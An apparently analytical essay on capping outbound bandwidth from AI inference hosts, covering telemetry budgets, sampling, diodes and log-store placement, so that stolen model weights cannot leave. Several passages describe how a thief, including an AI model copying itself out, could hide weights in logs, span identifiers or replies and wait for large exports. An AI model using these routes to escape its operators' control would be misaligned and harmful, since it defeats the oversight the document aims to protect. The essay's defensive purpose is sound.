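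Data hidden in a host's telemetry is useful to a thief only if the thief can collect it. Two public cases from 2020, neither involving model weights, show different ways intruders have collected stolen data.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes SUNBURST, a backdoor that intruders had inserted into signed updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring software. The malware disguised its traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, through which installations send usage data to SolarWinds. The victims included governments and technology and telecoms companies on several continents. The campaign probably began in the spring of 2020, and FireEye later attributed it to the group APT29. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that contact with the attackers' domain did not by itself prove that they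 had used the backdoor, so victims had to investigate further.

SUNBURST shows that traffic resembling telemetry can escape notice for months, even in well-defended organizations. But this traffic went to the attackers' servers, so a boundary that let Orion contact only its maker's addresses would probably have stopped it.

The other case shows why a list of approved addresses may not be enough. According to Kaspersky's *Attackers have found a new way to steal online shoppers’ payment details* (2020), thieves opened their own accounts with Google Analytics, a service that measures website traffic, and inserted those accounts' tracking code into about two dozen online shops. The code sent shoppers' card details to Google as analytics data, which the thieves could read in their accounts. Paganini (2020) explained in *Crooks leverage Google Analytics in web skimming attacks* that the shops'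 security settings already allowed Google Analytics because the shops used it themselves. An AI company that sends telemetry to an outside vendor runs a similar risk if anyone can open an account with that vendor. To prevent this, the boundary has to check which account receives the data as well as which company.

The amounts in this case were tiny, since a card number and its security code take up a few dozen bytes. An operator cannot tell from either case whether anyone would notice hundreds of gigabytes a day. If the false values do not make the telemetry larger than usual, an operator cannot detect them by counting bytes.

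If the boundary blocks both of these routes, the thief has to get the data from the operator's telemetry store or from someone who reads it. The assumption that anyone with code on the hosts can also read the logs is plausible for an insider, because companies tend to give many engineers access to logs. It is less plausible for an outsider who has broken into the hosts through a software flaw, or for an AI model trying to copy itself out. Either would need a second break-in, though the SUNBURST intruders evidently managed this, moving through their victims' networks with several sets of stolen credentials.

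The thief also needs the records to be kept. Character.AI keeps only about one log line in 6,000, and sampling at that rate would defeat most attempts, provided it happens on a machine the thief does not control. The thief then has to copy a very large amount of data out of the store. If the store is inside the boundary, the output cap applies to that copy as it does to any other outgoing traffic.

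In its 1993 guide, the National Computer Security Center left out channels that only administrators could use, reasoning that they have easier ways to leak secrets. An output cap blocks those easier routes for stealing weights, even for administrators. An administrator who can both change the hosts' software and export data from the telemetry store has everything needed to steal weights through telemetry.

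## Separating telemetry from model output and choosing where it is stored

Many serving hosts send replies, logs, metrics and spans through one network connection, often inside one encrypted tunnel, so a device at the boundary can count the bytes but can't identify the data. If 1,000 of the example hosts share such a path, they send 1.7 TB of text and 74 TB of telemetry a day. A thief who adds 1 TB of stolen weights raises that day's total by 1.3%, which is probably less than the normal day-to-day variation. On a path that carried only metrics, the same terabyte would more than double the traffic.

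A shared cap also lets one kind of traffic use the allowance another leaves unused. When few replies go out, such as at night, anyone who controls a host can use the rest of the allowance to send other data. At busy times, a burst of debugging logs can crowd out customers' replies, and an on-call engineer's quickest fix is to raise the cap. With separate limits, a flood of logs can crowd out only other logs. The operator can also shut off one kind of telemetry during an incident and keep serving customers.

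Separation helps least with logs, because the example hosts write about 26 TB of them a day and an extra terabyte would add only 4%. The operator also has to keep most logs from crossing the boundary.

### Interfaces, addresses and gateways

The most thorough way to separate telemetry is to give it its own network card and cable in every host. This makes the traffic simple to count, but the operator still needs a shared limit where the cables meet. Even at 10 megabits a second, which is very slow for a data centre, 1,000 cables could together carry 1 TB in about 13 minutes.

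It is cheaper to keep one cable and give each kind of telemetry its own destination address, with a network switch counting and limiting the traffic to each. An intruder who controls the host can put any label on its packets, so the switch should ignore labels and classify packets by destination, which is more dependable because it determines where a packet goes. Data sent to the metrics address reaches only the metrics gateway, which can discard anything that is not a metric. This works only if the switch blocks packets from the host to any address not on the operator's list.

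A gateway that handles one format can be a small program with strict rules. Google does something similar in Encrypted Zone, which checks metrics against an allowlist before they leave.

The operator can also separate telemetry by who produces it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* distinguishes platform metrics, such as firmware state, from guest metrics, which come from the workload and include throughput and application errors. The guidance is for confidential computing, in which hardware hides a workload's data from whoever runs the machines. In this setting, the model provider controls what the workload emits, and the platform operator controls whether anyone collects it. NVIDIA advises leaving the logging of prompts and replies off by default, since platform operators need signals about health, capacity and failures but not customers' text. An operator worried about theft could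 use the same distinction to set a tighter limit on guest metrics, because a compromised inference process can falsify them.

### Keeping the telemetry store inside the boundary

If the telemetry store is on the same side of the boundary as the hosts, the raw data never crosses it. Thiergart and colleagues give more general advice for saving bandwidth at the edge of a Weight Enclave. An organization can place systems that need large volumes of data inside the enclave. It can also process outputs there and send out only the result, for example by removing a model's reasoning from its replies or by aggregating many results into one. In another of their examples, a model inside the enclave writes a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside carry it out. None of the examples is about telemetry, but the advice fits a telemetry store well because it takes in terabytes and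 returns only a few kilobytes for most queries.

Other parts of the draft imply that the telemetry store should be outside the enclave. An enclave should contain only necessary software, all of it tested and signed, and systems that do not need direct access to the weights belong outside. A telemetry store does not need the weights. It is also a large program with many users, and if it ran inside the enclave, a flaw in it could give an intruder a foothold close to the weights. One compromise is to put the store in a separate zone, inside the boundary where outgoing bytes are limited but apart from the serving hosts. The hosts can send data to the store but accept nothing from it.

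A company with several sites would also need a separate log store at each one, because in the draft each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other. An engineer looking for a fault that affected five enclaves would have to search five stores. Copying the logs to one place would use up the outbound limit or require encrypted drives.

Anthropic operates its own telemetry store using a database from ClickHouse, which published an account of the project in July (ClickHouse, 2025). Use of Claude grew so fast in 2024 that searches in the previous system were timing out. Maruth Goyal, an engineer on the team, linked the choice of a replacement to the risk of stolen weights, saying "we very aggressively monitor any egress from our clusters" and that no data should leave the company's secure computing environment.

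That ruled out ClickHouse's hosted cloud service, although its design suited Anthropic. The open-source version could run anywhere but needed a lot of upkeep, and Goyal's team had only three people until January 2025. The two companies therefore adapted the cloud design into a custom, air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks and is run entirely by Anthropic's staff.

The air gap presumably cuts the store off only from ClickHouse and the internet, since Anthropic's engineers still have to reach it. ClickHouse gives no data volumes. It is also unclear whether the "secure computing environment" has the same boundary as the zone where Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth. If the limited zone is smaller, raw telemetry may still cross its boundary. The deployment also has a coordinating server in each of three availability zones, which are usually separate data centres. A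 store spread across separate data centres would not fit the SL5 draft's rule against direct links between enclaves.

### Request records written at the gateway

The API server, or front-end gateway, already receives every prompt and reply, so having it write the request records removes nearly half of the example host's telemetry.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also recommend logging queries and replies around the gateway, but their aim is to help operators catch customers who send huge numbers of queries to train a copy of the model. They call the gateway a "critical security chokepoint" and note that it sometimes runs in the same zone as the serving hosts, for example when it serves AI agents. The gateway's position matters for the cap because, if it is inside the boundary, every long prompt has to cross the boundary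 on its way to storage unless the store is inside too. If the gateway is outside, it can store a record of each exchange without any further crossing.

An intruder on the host can't alter the gateway's records, but those records contain only what passes through the gateway. If the operator strips out the model's reasoning before the reply leaves, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, the gateway never receives it. The operator can keep the reasoning in the inside store, since an investigator may badly want it when a model has misbehaved. The gateway also can't record a prompt that the customer's software has encrypted so that only the serving host can read it.

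Customers may want a say in where the logs are stored. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief welcomes an arrangement in which the bank stores the logs under its own encryption keys while Anthropic runs the misuse detection. The motives are privacy and regulation, but the arrangement also affects the output cap. A gateway outside the boundary can write the logs without the serving hosts sending any extra bytes, whereas if the hosts wrote them, the operator would have to open a high-volume path from the weights to an address that another company controls.

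### Measurements from equipment the host does not control

A switch can count a host's traffic, a power meter can measure its electricity use, and the gateway can time its replies. Taking these measurements outside the host saves few bytes, but an intruder on the host cannot rewrite them. The intruder could still influence a power reading by making the machine work harder, but the meter sets how large the readings are and how often they are sent. A meter that sends four bytes every 15 seconds sends 23 kB a day. Even if intruders could choose every bit, 1,000 such meters would take more than a century to send 1 TB.

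Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. As Guo and Tomlinson explain, it works independently of the host's operating system and sends temperature, power draw and fan speed over a separate management network. Its readings could replace the host's own reports. But the controller can also change how the machine starts up and install low-level software, and researchers have found flaws that give attackers full remote access to controllers or let them move from a controller to the host. An intruder who moved from the host to its controller would gain a second route for sending data out. The operator should therefore count the bytes leaving the management network along with other outgoing bytes.

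Engineers cannot determine from equipment outside the host why a request was slow or which part of the program failed, so they still need logs and spans from the host.

### One-way links

A data diode passes data in only one direction because its sending and receiving circuits are physically separate. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), data-centre operators can use diodes to bring power and cooling readings out of protected control networks. Live monitoring otherwise requires permanently open network ports. One global operator is exploring diodes as a way to find spare power and cooling across all its sites.

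An outward diode blocks incoming commands, which addresses the main fear in a control network, that somebody will switch off the cooling remotely. The main fear with model weights is that they will be sent out, and the diode passes stolen weights as readily as temperature readings. It does prevent an outsider from using the telemetry link to steer malicious software on the host, but software that has already reached the weights may need no further instructions, and an AI model trying to copy itself out would need none.

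The diode's maximum speed does limit how fast data can be stolen. At 1 gigabit a second, a single diode serving the whole fleet could pass 1 TB in 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take just over nine days.

An inward diode prevents any theft through its link. The operator cannot use one for customers' traffic, because replies have to come out, but can use one to send software updates and new intrusion-detection rules to the systems inside.

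Diodes are awkward to run. Many monitoring programs need a reply from the other end, so the operator has to install a proxy on each side that imitates the system on the other, as Owl Cyber Defense's *How Can SIEM Work with Air-Gapped Networks?* explains. The sender also gets no confirmation that a record arrived. If the operator sends important records twice in case one copy is lost, those records use twice as much of the allowance.

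Some systems need traffic in both directions. In a March 2026 pilot, Phaidra, CoreWeave, Nvidia and Applied Digital used AI to direct cooling to GPUs before they overheated, which cut the number of temperature spikes by 75 to 80%. Uptime Intelligence considers it likely that the system needs a continuous two-way connection between the racks and the cooling controls to respond within ten seconds. The pilot also sent data to the cloud. To get the same benefit under an output cap, an operator would have to run the whole control loop inside the boundary or leave room under the cap for the data it sends out.

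### What still leaves when the store stays inside

Storing telemetry inside the boundary stops it from leaving in bulk, but people outside still search it, watch dashboards and receive alerts. The next table uses invented but moderate figures for a fleet of 1,000 hosts.

| Outgoing data | Assumption | GB per day |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 10,000 searches of 100 kB | 1.0 |
| Dashboards | 100 dashboards, 50 kB every 30 s | 14.4 |
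| Alerts | 1,000 alerts of 2 kB | 0.002 |
| Vendor support | One 5 GB diagnostic file a week | 0.7 |
| All | | 16 |

This volume is less than a four-thousandth of the raw telemetry. A thief who could use all of it would need about two months to remove 1 TB of weights, compared with about 20 minutes if the raw telemetry crossed. Compressing the weights 16-fold would cut the two months to under four days. Dashboards account for most of the volume, and refreshing them every five minutes instead of every 30 seconds would lower the total to about 3 GB a day. Removing the uncompressed weights would then take more than 300 days.

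Moving the store inside also gives a thief more time. Trace and span identifiers alone could carry 1 TB from 1,000 hosts into the store in 4.5 days, and the hidden data would stay there until the operator deleted the records. With six months of retention, up to 40 TB could accumulate. The thief can wait for someone to make a large export, such as a backup to another site or a day's logs for a research project.

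An estimate of how much hidden data raw records can carry does not apply to search results. Most of a raw log line is context that a verifier can check, but a search can return only the fields that nobody can check. The operator should therefore assume that every byte of a search result could be stolen data, and limit search results, dashboards, exports and support files separately from the telemetry that flows into the store. The boundary device should count the bytes leaving the store, because a compromised store could misreport how much it has sent.

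Vendor support files need particular care. They go to another company, often in a format that only the vendor's tools can read, and engineers tend to send them in a hurry when something has broken.

### What defenders and engineers lose

Security teams detect intruders by comparing events from many systems. An odd login on a laptop and an unfamiliar program on a serving host may each look harmless alone. A team watching one system at a time would have had trouble following the SUNBURST intruders from one stolen login to the next. If the serving hosts' logs stay inside the boundary, central monitoring won't fully cover the company's most valuable machines.

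Because an output cap limits only outgoing bytes, the operator can close the gap inexpensively by copying laptop, login and network logs from the rest of the company into the boundary and making the comparison there. These logs could contain malicious input, so the system that reads them should be separate from the hosts that hold the weights.

Misuse investigators lose less, because they mostly need prompts and replies. If the gateway writes those records outside the boundary, investigators can work much as before.

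Engineers looking for faults probably lose the most. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Engineers often don't know in advance which log line will matter, so a summary chosen beforehand may leave out the cause of a failure. They may also need outside help. Before Anthropic changed systems, its database operators spent much of their time asking the supplier's support staff for help. Outside experts can't log in remotely to an air-gapped store, so a company that runs its own needs more of that expertise on its staff or has to send the supplier files.

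### Who has to keep which records

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), memorandum M-26-14 from the director of the White House budget office, sets the US government's current rules on logging. The rules bind federal agencies and cover systems that companies run on an agency's behalf. They exempt national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An AI company that serves the public has no duty under the memorandum, but one that operates a model for a civilian agency may have to meet its terms.

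Agencies must keep logs immediately searchable for six months after creation and retrievable for a year. The memorandum is not fully consistent, because its maturity scale requires only three months of immediate search at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. The required logs must support tasks such as identifying who performed an action, where a connection went, who gained new privileges and how much data an incident affected. These tasks do not obviously require a span for every step of a request or a GPU temperature every 15 seconds, so an operator could meet the rules with much less than a serving host's full telemetry.

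Vought's memorandum also lets agencies store logs inside the boundary. They can keep logs in several places, as long as the agency's top-level security team has ready access to them. The previous rules, from 2021, required agencies to retain vast quantities of logs, which most agencies found unworkable and not worth the cost.

NSA's annex on continuous monitoring applies to a narrower group because it is part of Commercial Solutions for Classified, a programme in which government customers protect classified networks with layers of commercial products. An AI company would have to follow it only if it built or ran such a network. According to NSA's *Capability Package & Annex Schedule*, version 2.0.0 of the annex will let customers with many sites consolidate their monitoring. That could conflict with keeping a separate store at each site, because consolidation normally means sending logs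 elsewhere. NSA projected a release in August 2025, but the schedule does not mark this version as released, although it marks some other entries that way.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, published in July 2026, calls for automatic, real-time logging wherever people or programs touch data, and for extensive monitoring by a security operations centre. It also suggests that some high-security data centres could limit the rate of data through their incoming and outgoing gateways, but it gives no figure for the limit and does not discuss how the extra logs would fit under it. The draft is voluntary for private companies, which had until September 25, 2026 to comment. It could become more binding later, since earlier NIST publications have ended up in federal contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

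None of these documents requires an operator to send all of a serving host's raw telemetry outside the boundary. They do require or recommend that security staff have quick access to the relevant records, so a store inside the boundary has to provide that access.

### Searching inside, sending out alerts and granting exceptions

A security analyst outside the boundary can send in a search and receive an answer as short as a count or a list of host names. The search does not count toward an output cap. An analyst who needs to read thousands of lines can use a workstation inside the boundary.

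AI agents may do much of this searching. Goyal told ClickHouse of plans to connect models such as Claude Code directly to Anthropic's store so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language. An agent inside the boundary that reads a million log lines and sends out one paragraph saves a great deal of bandwidth, but an agent outside the boundary that pulls in raw results could use up an allowance much faster than a person. If the operator counts AI models among the possible intruders, there is also a conflict of interest, because the same model might run on the serving hosts and choose what leaves the store.

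Alerts are the easiest part to export. Detection programs inside the boundary examine the full telemetry and send the central team a message when a rule fires. At 2 kB each, 1,000 alerts a day come to 2 MB. Each alert needs to include only the rule, host and time, and the team can search for the rest. However, alerts cover only what somebody thought to write a rule for, so analysts hunting for a new kind of attack need to search the underlying records.

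Engineers will sometimes need raw data outside the boundary, for example during a long, unexplained outage. The operator can grant a temporary exception that specifies a person, a purpose and an end time, and have the boundary device record what leaves. A second person should approve the exception. Anthropic lists two-party authorization among its measures for protecting weights, though not specifically for logs. At the memorandum's highest maturity level, which is optional, agencies grant access to logs only when someone needs it and require two approvals to dispose of old logs.

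Each exception needs a limit in bytes as well as hours, because four hours of raw telemetry from 20 of the example hosts comes to about 250 GB, a quarter of a 1 TB model. Log lines alone, compressed tenfold, would come to about 9 GB. The operator should also add up the exceptions over the year. An intruder on a host can cause the fault that justifies an exception, so repeated exceptions for the same machines are a reason to investigate.

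When an agency knows or suspects that someone has compromised a federal network, Vought requires it to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows and, where practicable, within the time they ask for. An intruder may still control the hosts then, and the logs may contain stolen data. The agency and the investigators can agree on the format and means of delivery, so they could agree to search the logs inside the boundary. If the investigators need full copies, the operator can hand over encrypted drives. Those drives may contain a copy of the weights, so they should get the same protection as any other copy.

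## Byte budgets, sampling and aggregation

Telemetry that still has to cross the boundary needs a byte budget, its own share of the output cap. If the weights take up S bytes after compression and the operator wants a theft to take at least T days, the fleet can send at most S / T bytes a day. For 1 TB of compressed weights and a minimum of one year, that is 2.74 GB a day across the fleet. With 1,000 hosts, each can send 2.74 MB a day, or about 32 bytes a second. The example host sends about 27,000 times as much telemetry.

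The budget shrinks as the compression factor S grows. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues thought feasible, a year's budget falls to 171 MB a day for the fleet, or 2 bytes a second per host. The budget also grows with model size. A reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights* put frontier models at 1 to 10 TB, and a 10 TB model has a budget of 27 GB a day without compression.

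The choice of T is also debatable. An operator that replaces its model every three months might decide that making a theft take three months is enough, which allows 11 GB a day. That is reasonable if each model is trained from scratch, but if the new model is a light revision of the old one, a thief can probably still use most of what they have collected.

### What the replies already let through

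The 1,000 example hosts generate 1.7 TB of reply text a day, more than 600 times the one-year budget of 2.74 GB a day. No operator could run this service within that budget if every byte of the replies counted. The value of cutting telemetry further therefore depends on how much data a thief could send through the replies anyway.

Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much data a thief could hide in replies if the operator checks them by re-running a random sample. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits (log₂ 200,000). On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the maximum, while wrongly flagging about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. They calculated the 0.5% by counting the tokens their verifier would accept at each position and allowing 3 bits for each token it classified as only suspicious. The results were slightly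 worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, a range that includes the example host's average prompt.

At 5,000 tokens a second, 0.5% of 17.6 bits per token comes to 4.8 MB a day per host. The earlier estimate of 8.6 MB was looser because it counted all 32 bits of a token's four bytes. The fleet's checked replies could carry 4.8 GB a day, so a thief would need 210 days to send 1 TB if the hosts sent no telemetry. The next table includes telemetry and assumes that a thief can use every byte of it and, where nobody checks the replies, every byte of those too.

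| Telemetry per host per day | Time for 1 TB, replies unchecked | Time for 1 TB, replies checked |
|---|---|---|
| 74 GB | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 7.4 GB | 2.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 100 MB | 13.1 hours | 9.5 days |
| 10 MB | 13.8 hours | 68 days |
| 1 MB | 13.9 hours | 174 days |
| None | 13.9 hours | 210 days |

Checking replies achieves almost nothing if the operator leaves telemetry alone. If nobody checks the replies, cutting telemetry from 100 MB to nothing adds less than an hour to the theft, and engineers lose their logs. If replies are checked, cutting telemetry from 100 MB to 1 MB adds more than five months. As a rough guide, once telemetry can carry only a tenth of what the replies can, removing the rest lengthens the theft by at most 10%. For the example host with checked replies, telemetry reaches that level at about 0.5 MB a day.

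Compressing replies can partly replace checking them. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that a language model can compress chat replies about fivefold without loss, and about tenfold after extra training on similar text. The operator could lower the cap on replies by the same factor, so stealing the weights through unchecked replies would take three to six days instead of 14 hours.

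### The token bucket

Engineers often enforce a rate limit with a method called a token bucket. The tokens are permissions to send one byte each and have nothing to do with the tokens a model writes, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. It works as follows:

1. The limiter keeps a balance of credits, which can never exceed a fixed maximum, the burst.
2. It adds credits at a fixed rate. When the balance is at the maximum, it throws new credits away.
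3. When a message arrives, the limiter compares the message's size with the balance. If there are enough credits, it subtracts them and lets the message through.
4. If there are too few, it holds the message back or discards it.

In any period, the sender can spend only the credits that were there at the start and those that have arrived since. The most that can pass is therefore

burst + rate × time

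With a burst of 50 MB and a rate of 10 kB a second, at most 914 MB can pass in a day. Suppose the balance is full when a program on the host crashes and sends a 30 MB log. The log passes at once and leaves 20 MB of credits. Ten minutes later the balance is 26 MB, so a 40 MB file would have to wait another 23 minutes.

Over months, the rate matters far more than the burst. At 10 KB a second each, 1,000 hosts can send 864 GB a day, which over a year comes to 315 times the annual budget. Over a few seconds, only the burst matters. If all 1,000 hosts have full balances, they can send 50 GB at once, or 80% of a 1 TB model that a thief has compressed 16-fold. The operator should therefore keep the fleet's combined burst to a small fraction of the compressed weights' size. The limiter should also start with an empty balance, because otherwise every restart would allow a new burst.

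The rate has to be somewhat higher than normal use, or ordinary variation would exhaust the budget. Another reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights* argued that a cautious thief can use only this spare capacity, because filling the whole cap would block every customer's reply and somebody would notice. The argument is weaker for telemetry, because missing log lines attract much less attention than a failed service. A thief might therefore replace a good part of the normal telemetry as well as using the spare capacity.

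### Budgets for each host and for the whole fleet

A fleet-wide limit at the boundary lets a faulty host use allowance that healthy hosts don't need, but it also lets one compromised host use the entire 2.74 GB a day and finish the theft in a year.

With a separate limit of 2.74 MB a day for each host, a thief who controls one host would need 1,000 years. But busy hosts can't use the allowance that quiet hosts leave unused, and the total allowance rises with the number of hosts. If the company grows from 1,000 hosts to 5,000 and gives each new host the same allowance, the minimum theft time falls from a year to 73 days, even though nobody decided to relax the cap.

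An operator can combine the two by keeping the fleet-wide limit of 2.74 GB and letting each host use up to ten times its equal share, or 27 MB a day. A faulty host could then exceed its equal share, while a thief with ten hosts would need ten years. A company that serves several models can also set tighter limits on the hosts running the most capable ones. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing what models write, proposes the same for replies.

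Common telemetry stores already offer both kinds of limit, mainly to prevent overload. Cortex, an open-source store for metrics, receives incoming data through machines called distributors. According to Cortex's *Rate Limiting*, each distributor runs a token bucket for every tenant, meaning a team or customer with its own account. A second limit caps the total each distributor accepts from all tenants. Loki, a store for logs, has a setting that decides whether the distributors share one limit. Grafana warns that changing it from "global" to "local" multiplies the effective limit by the number of distributors. With ten distributors, this seemingly minor change makes the budget ten times larger.

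### When the budget runs out

Faults use up budgets quickly because most companies keep every error message instead of sampling them. The example host writes 200 log lines a second. If its agent keeps 1 routine line in 10,000, it sends one line every 50 seconds. If a fault then turns 1% of the lines into errors, it sends two lines a second, a hundred times the usual rate. Across 1,000 hosts, these lines would use up the fleet's daily budget of 2.74 GB in about 15 minutes.

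The simplest way to enforce a byte budget is to drop whatever exceeds it, but engineers then lose the records of the fault they are trying to understand. A flood of errors could also push out the records of an intrusion. Logins, changes of privilege and similar security events should therefore have a separate budget that other logs can't use.

Delaying the excess loses no records as long as the queue has room, and a token bucket keeps the long-run total within bounds. But an hour of the fault above produces 10.8 GB, which would take about four days to send. By then most of it is useless for fixing the fault, and new records are waiting behind it. Letting old records expire is safer than lifting the limit to clear the queue, which an engineer will be tempted to do.

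Summaries preserve the most information per byte. A collector that counts 20 kinds of error on each of 1,000 hosts every minute, at four bytes a count, sends 4.8 MB an hour instead of 10.8 GB. The counts show which hosts failed, how and when, but not why.

If there is a telemetry store inside the boundary, it is usually best to keep the full records there and send out the summary. Without one, the agent can keep the excess on the host's disk. Chronosphere's *Monitoring and Alerting Backpressure in Fluent Bit* describes a setting that does this and another that pauses the input when memory is full. Records on the host's disk may help an engineer with an ordinary fault, but an intruder who controls the host can alter or delete them.

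Any of these policies will eventually frustrate an engineer who needs the data, and the obvious remedy is to raise the limit. Grafana's troubleshooting guide for Loki lists that remedy first, ahead of filtering, sampling and collecting from fewer sources. Its example sets the rate to 8 MB a second, or 691 GB a day, which is enough for 1 TB in about 35 hours. This is sound advice when a limit only protects a store from overload, but an engineer used to following it may not realize that a particular limit protects the weights.

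Raising the fleet's budget a hundredfold for even one day allows 274 GB to leave, more than a quarter of the model. The operator can keep a running total for the year and make up for each increase with lower limits afterwards. If Thiergart and colleagues' hardware-enforced cap limits the total across all the separate budgets, a tired engineer who raises one budget can at worst take allowance from another kind of traffic.

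### Limits in common tools

Several widely used programs have settings that resemble a byte budget. They differ in what they count and where they run.

| Tool | What it limits | Response to excess | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Bit, throttle filter | Log messages per interval | Drops them | Usually the host |
| Fluent Bit, memory limit | Data waiting in memory | Pauses the input | Usually the host |
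| OpenTelemetry Collector, memory limiter | The collector's own memory | Refuses data, which the sender should retry | The host or a separate machine |
| Prometheus, scrape limits | Bytes and readings per collection, and labels per reading | Rejects the whole collection | The collecting server |
| Loki, ingestion limit | Megabytes per second | Rejects data, which the sender can retry | The distributor |
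| Cortex, ingestion limit | Readings per second | Rejects them | The distributor, and partly the storage machines |

An intruder with full control of a host can switch off any limit that runs there, so the two Fluent Bit limits usually work only on a host that hasn't been compromised. They still keep the output from ordinary faults within the budget. The Collector's limiter can run on a separate machine, where an intruder on the host can't change it.

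The Fluent Bit filter also limits messages by number, regardless of size. An example in Fluent Bit's *Throttle* allows 1,000 messages a second on average, which is 17 GB a day at 200 bytes each and 130 GB at 1.5 kB. With a limit of 60 messages a minute, all 60 can pass in the first second, and the filter then drops everything for the rest of the minute, whereas a limit of one message a second allows the same total at an even rate. Fluent Bit recommends long intervals for rare but important events, and short intervals averaged over a long window for steady streams.

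The Collector's limiter is even less like a budget. It checks memory use at regular intervals, ideally every second, and refuses new data when use exceeds a threshold, to keep the Collector from crashing (*Memory Limiter Processor*, 2025). A Collector that forwards data as fast as it arrives may never reach the threshold, however many bytes pass through.

Prometheus, a common open-source metrics system, collects readings by requesting them from each host. The requesting server applies any limits, so they still bind a compromised host if the server is a separate machine. By default there is no limit. The configuration reference gives 100 MB as an example of a maximum response size, which allows 576 GB a day from each host at one request every 15 seconds. An operator who wants a daily budget has to divide it by the number of requests per day to get the maximum response size. If a response exceeds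 that maximum, Prometheus loses all the readings in that collection.

Developers at Red Hat, which includes Prometheus in its OpenShift platform, found that limiting the number of readings did not completely protect the server from a host that offered millions of series. One likely reason is that Prometheus counts the readings only after it has received the response and applied its relabeling rules. The developers planned to add a limit in bytes, scaled to the size of the cluster, partly to contain a malicious host.

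Loki has a similar weakness for this purpose. Its distributor can reject data only after receiving it, so if the boundary lies between the host and the distributor, the rejected bytes have already crossed it, and each retry sends them across again.

Redwood Research's proposal described upload limits as relatively simple to enforce. This is true when one device counts every byte on a link, but much less so when half a dozen tools count messages, readings and memory. Rinberg and colleagues recommend limits on all outbound channels alongside their check on replies. For telemetry, the natural place to enforce these limits is the boundary device, and the tools' own settings can then keep honest hosts well below them.

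The operator should also test the limit. The US government control that Thiergart and colleagues build on calls for regular exfiltration tests as well as prevention. A simple test is to send dummy data through every telemetry route at once from a machine that holds no weights, and measure how much arrives.

### Choosing which records to keep

Sampling is the usual way to fit logs and traces into a small budget. According to ClickHouse, Character.AI keeps all errors and warnings, but only 1 in 10,000 routine lines from its backbone services and 1 in 100 from the rest. A strict cap would require a rate close to 1 in 10,000. The example host writes 300 kB of log lines a second, so a budget of 32 bytes a second has room for about 1 line in 9,500.

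These rates fit poorly with the company's published totals. Keeping 1 in 10,000 of 300 trillion lines a month leaves 30 billion of the roughly 50 billion lines kept. If the other services kept 1 in 100, the remaining 20 billion lines would represent at most 2 trillion written. That is under 1% of the total, yet ClickHouse attributes about 40% of the logs to those services. The rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because they are settings an engineer chose.

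Character.AI also leaves detailed debugging logs out of its live service. Mustafa Yildirim, its first site reliability engineer, argues that error logs should contain enough to reproduce a fault in staging. Staging is a test copy of the service with full logging switched on. This approach suits an output cap well, because staging logs need no size limit if staging runs a model that nobody would want to steal.

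Head sampling is one of three common ways to choose which records to keep. The first machine to receive a request decides at random whether to keep the request's records, and passes that decision along with the request. Every machine that handles the request follows the same decision, so none has to send records for requests that weren't selected. Because the decision is made before anyone knows which requests will fail, head sampling discards rare failures at the same rate as everything else.

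In tail sampling, a collector holds each request's records until the request has finished, then keeps only those from slow or failed requests. This gives engineers far more useful data per byte. But every record has to reach the collector, so the collector must be inside the boundary. It also needs enough memory to hold the spans, which take up 9 MB for one minute of the example host's requests, or 9 GB for 1,000 hosts. All the spans of a request must reach the same collector.

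In hash sampling, each machine applies the same hash function to a request's identifier and keeps the request's records if the result is below a threshold, so the machines make the same choice without communicating. A host that creates its own identifiers can influence which records are kept. To prevent this, a machine outside the host can create the identifiers, or the collector can add a secret key to the function.

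Rinberg and colleagues similarly require that a thief be unable to predict which replies they will check, because the thief would otherwise hide data in the unchecked ones. With telemetry, a thief who could predict which records the collector keeps would hide data in those, and keeping the choice secret prevents both.

### What a sample misses

If an event appears in k records and the collector keeps each with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

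1 − (1 − p)^k

If each record is sampled with a probability of 1 in 10,000, an event that leaves 1,000 records has a 9.5% chance of appearing in the sample. It would have to leave about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance. At a sampling probability of 1 in 100, about 300 records give the same 95% chance.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator is looking for. Suppose a bug affects one request in a million. The example fleet serves 10,000 requests a second, so the bug occurs 864 times a day. If each occurrence leaves one record, the sample has about an 8% chance of including any of them that day. If an intruder leaves a few dozen routine log lines, the sample will almost certainly include none of them.

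Sampling is much better at finding patterns that appear in a large share of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends 1 TB of text a day as 500 million messages of 2 kB each. If a thief alters 1% of them, a random sample of 1 in 10,000 would contain about 500 altered messages a day. Engineers can also estimate totals by multiplying the sample's counts by 10,000. If an event leaves a million records, the sample contains about 100 of them, and the estimate is usually within 10 to 20% of the true total.

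### Sampling on a machine the host does not control

Character.AI and OpenAI both sample logs on the servers that write them. According to CNCF, OpenAI's engineers can change the sampling rates while the service is running. Sampling on the server is the most efficient option because discarded lines never use the network, but a compromised server can stop discarding lines.

Sampling protects the boundary only if a separate machine does it before the data crosses. The 1,000 example hosts write 26 TB of log lines a day. If a collector inside the boundary passes on 1 in 10,000 lines at random, 2.6 GB leaves each day, and a thief who hides data in the logs gets out at most 1 in 10,000 of it on average, however they arrange it. If the collector is outside the boundary, all 26 TB crosses before it is sampled. The company still saves on storage, but the cap has to be 10,000 times higher.

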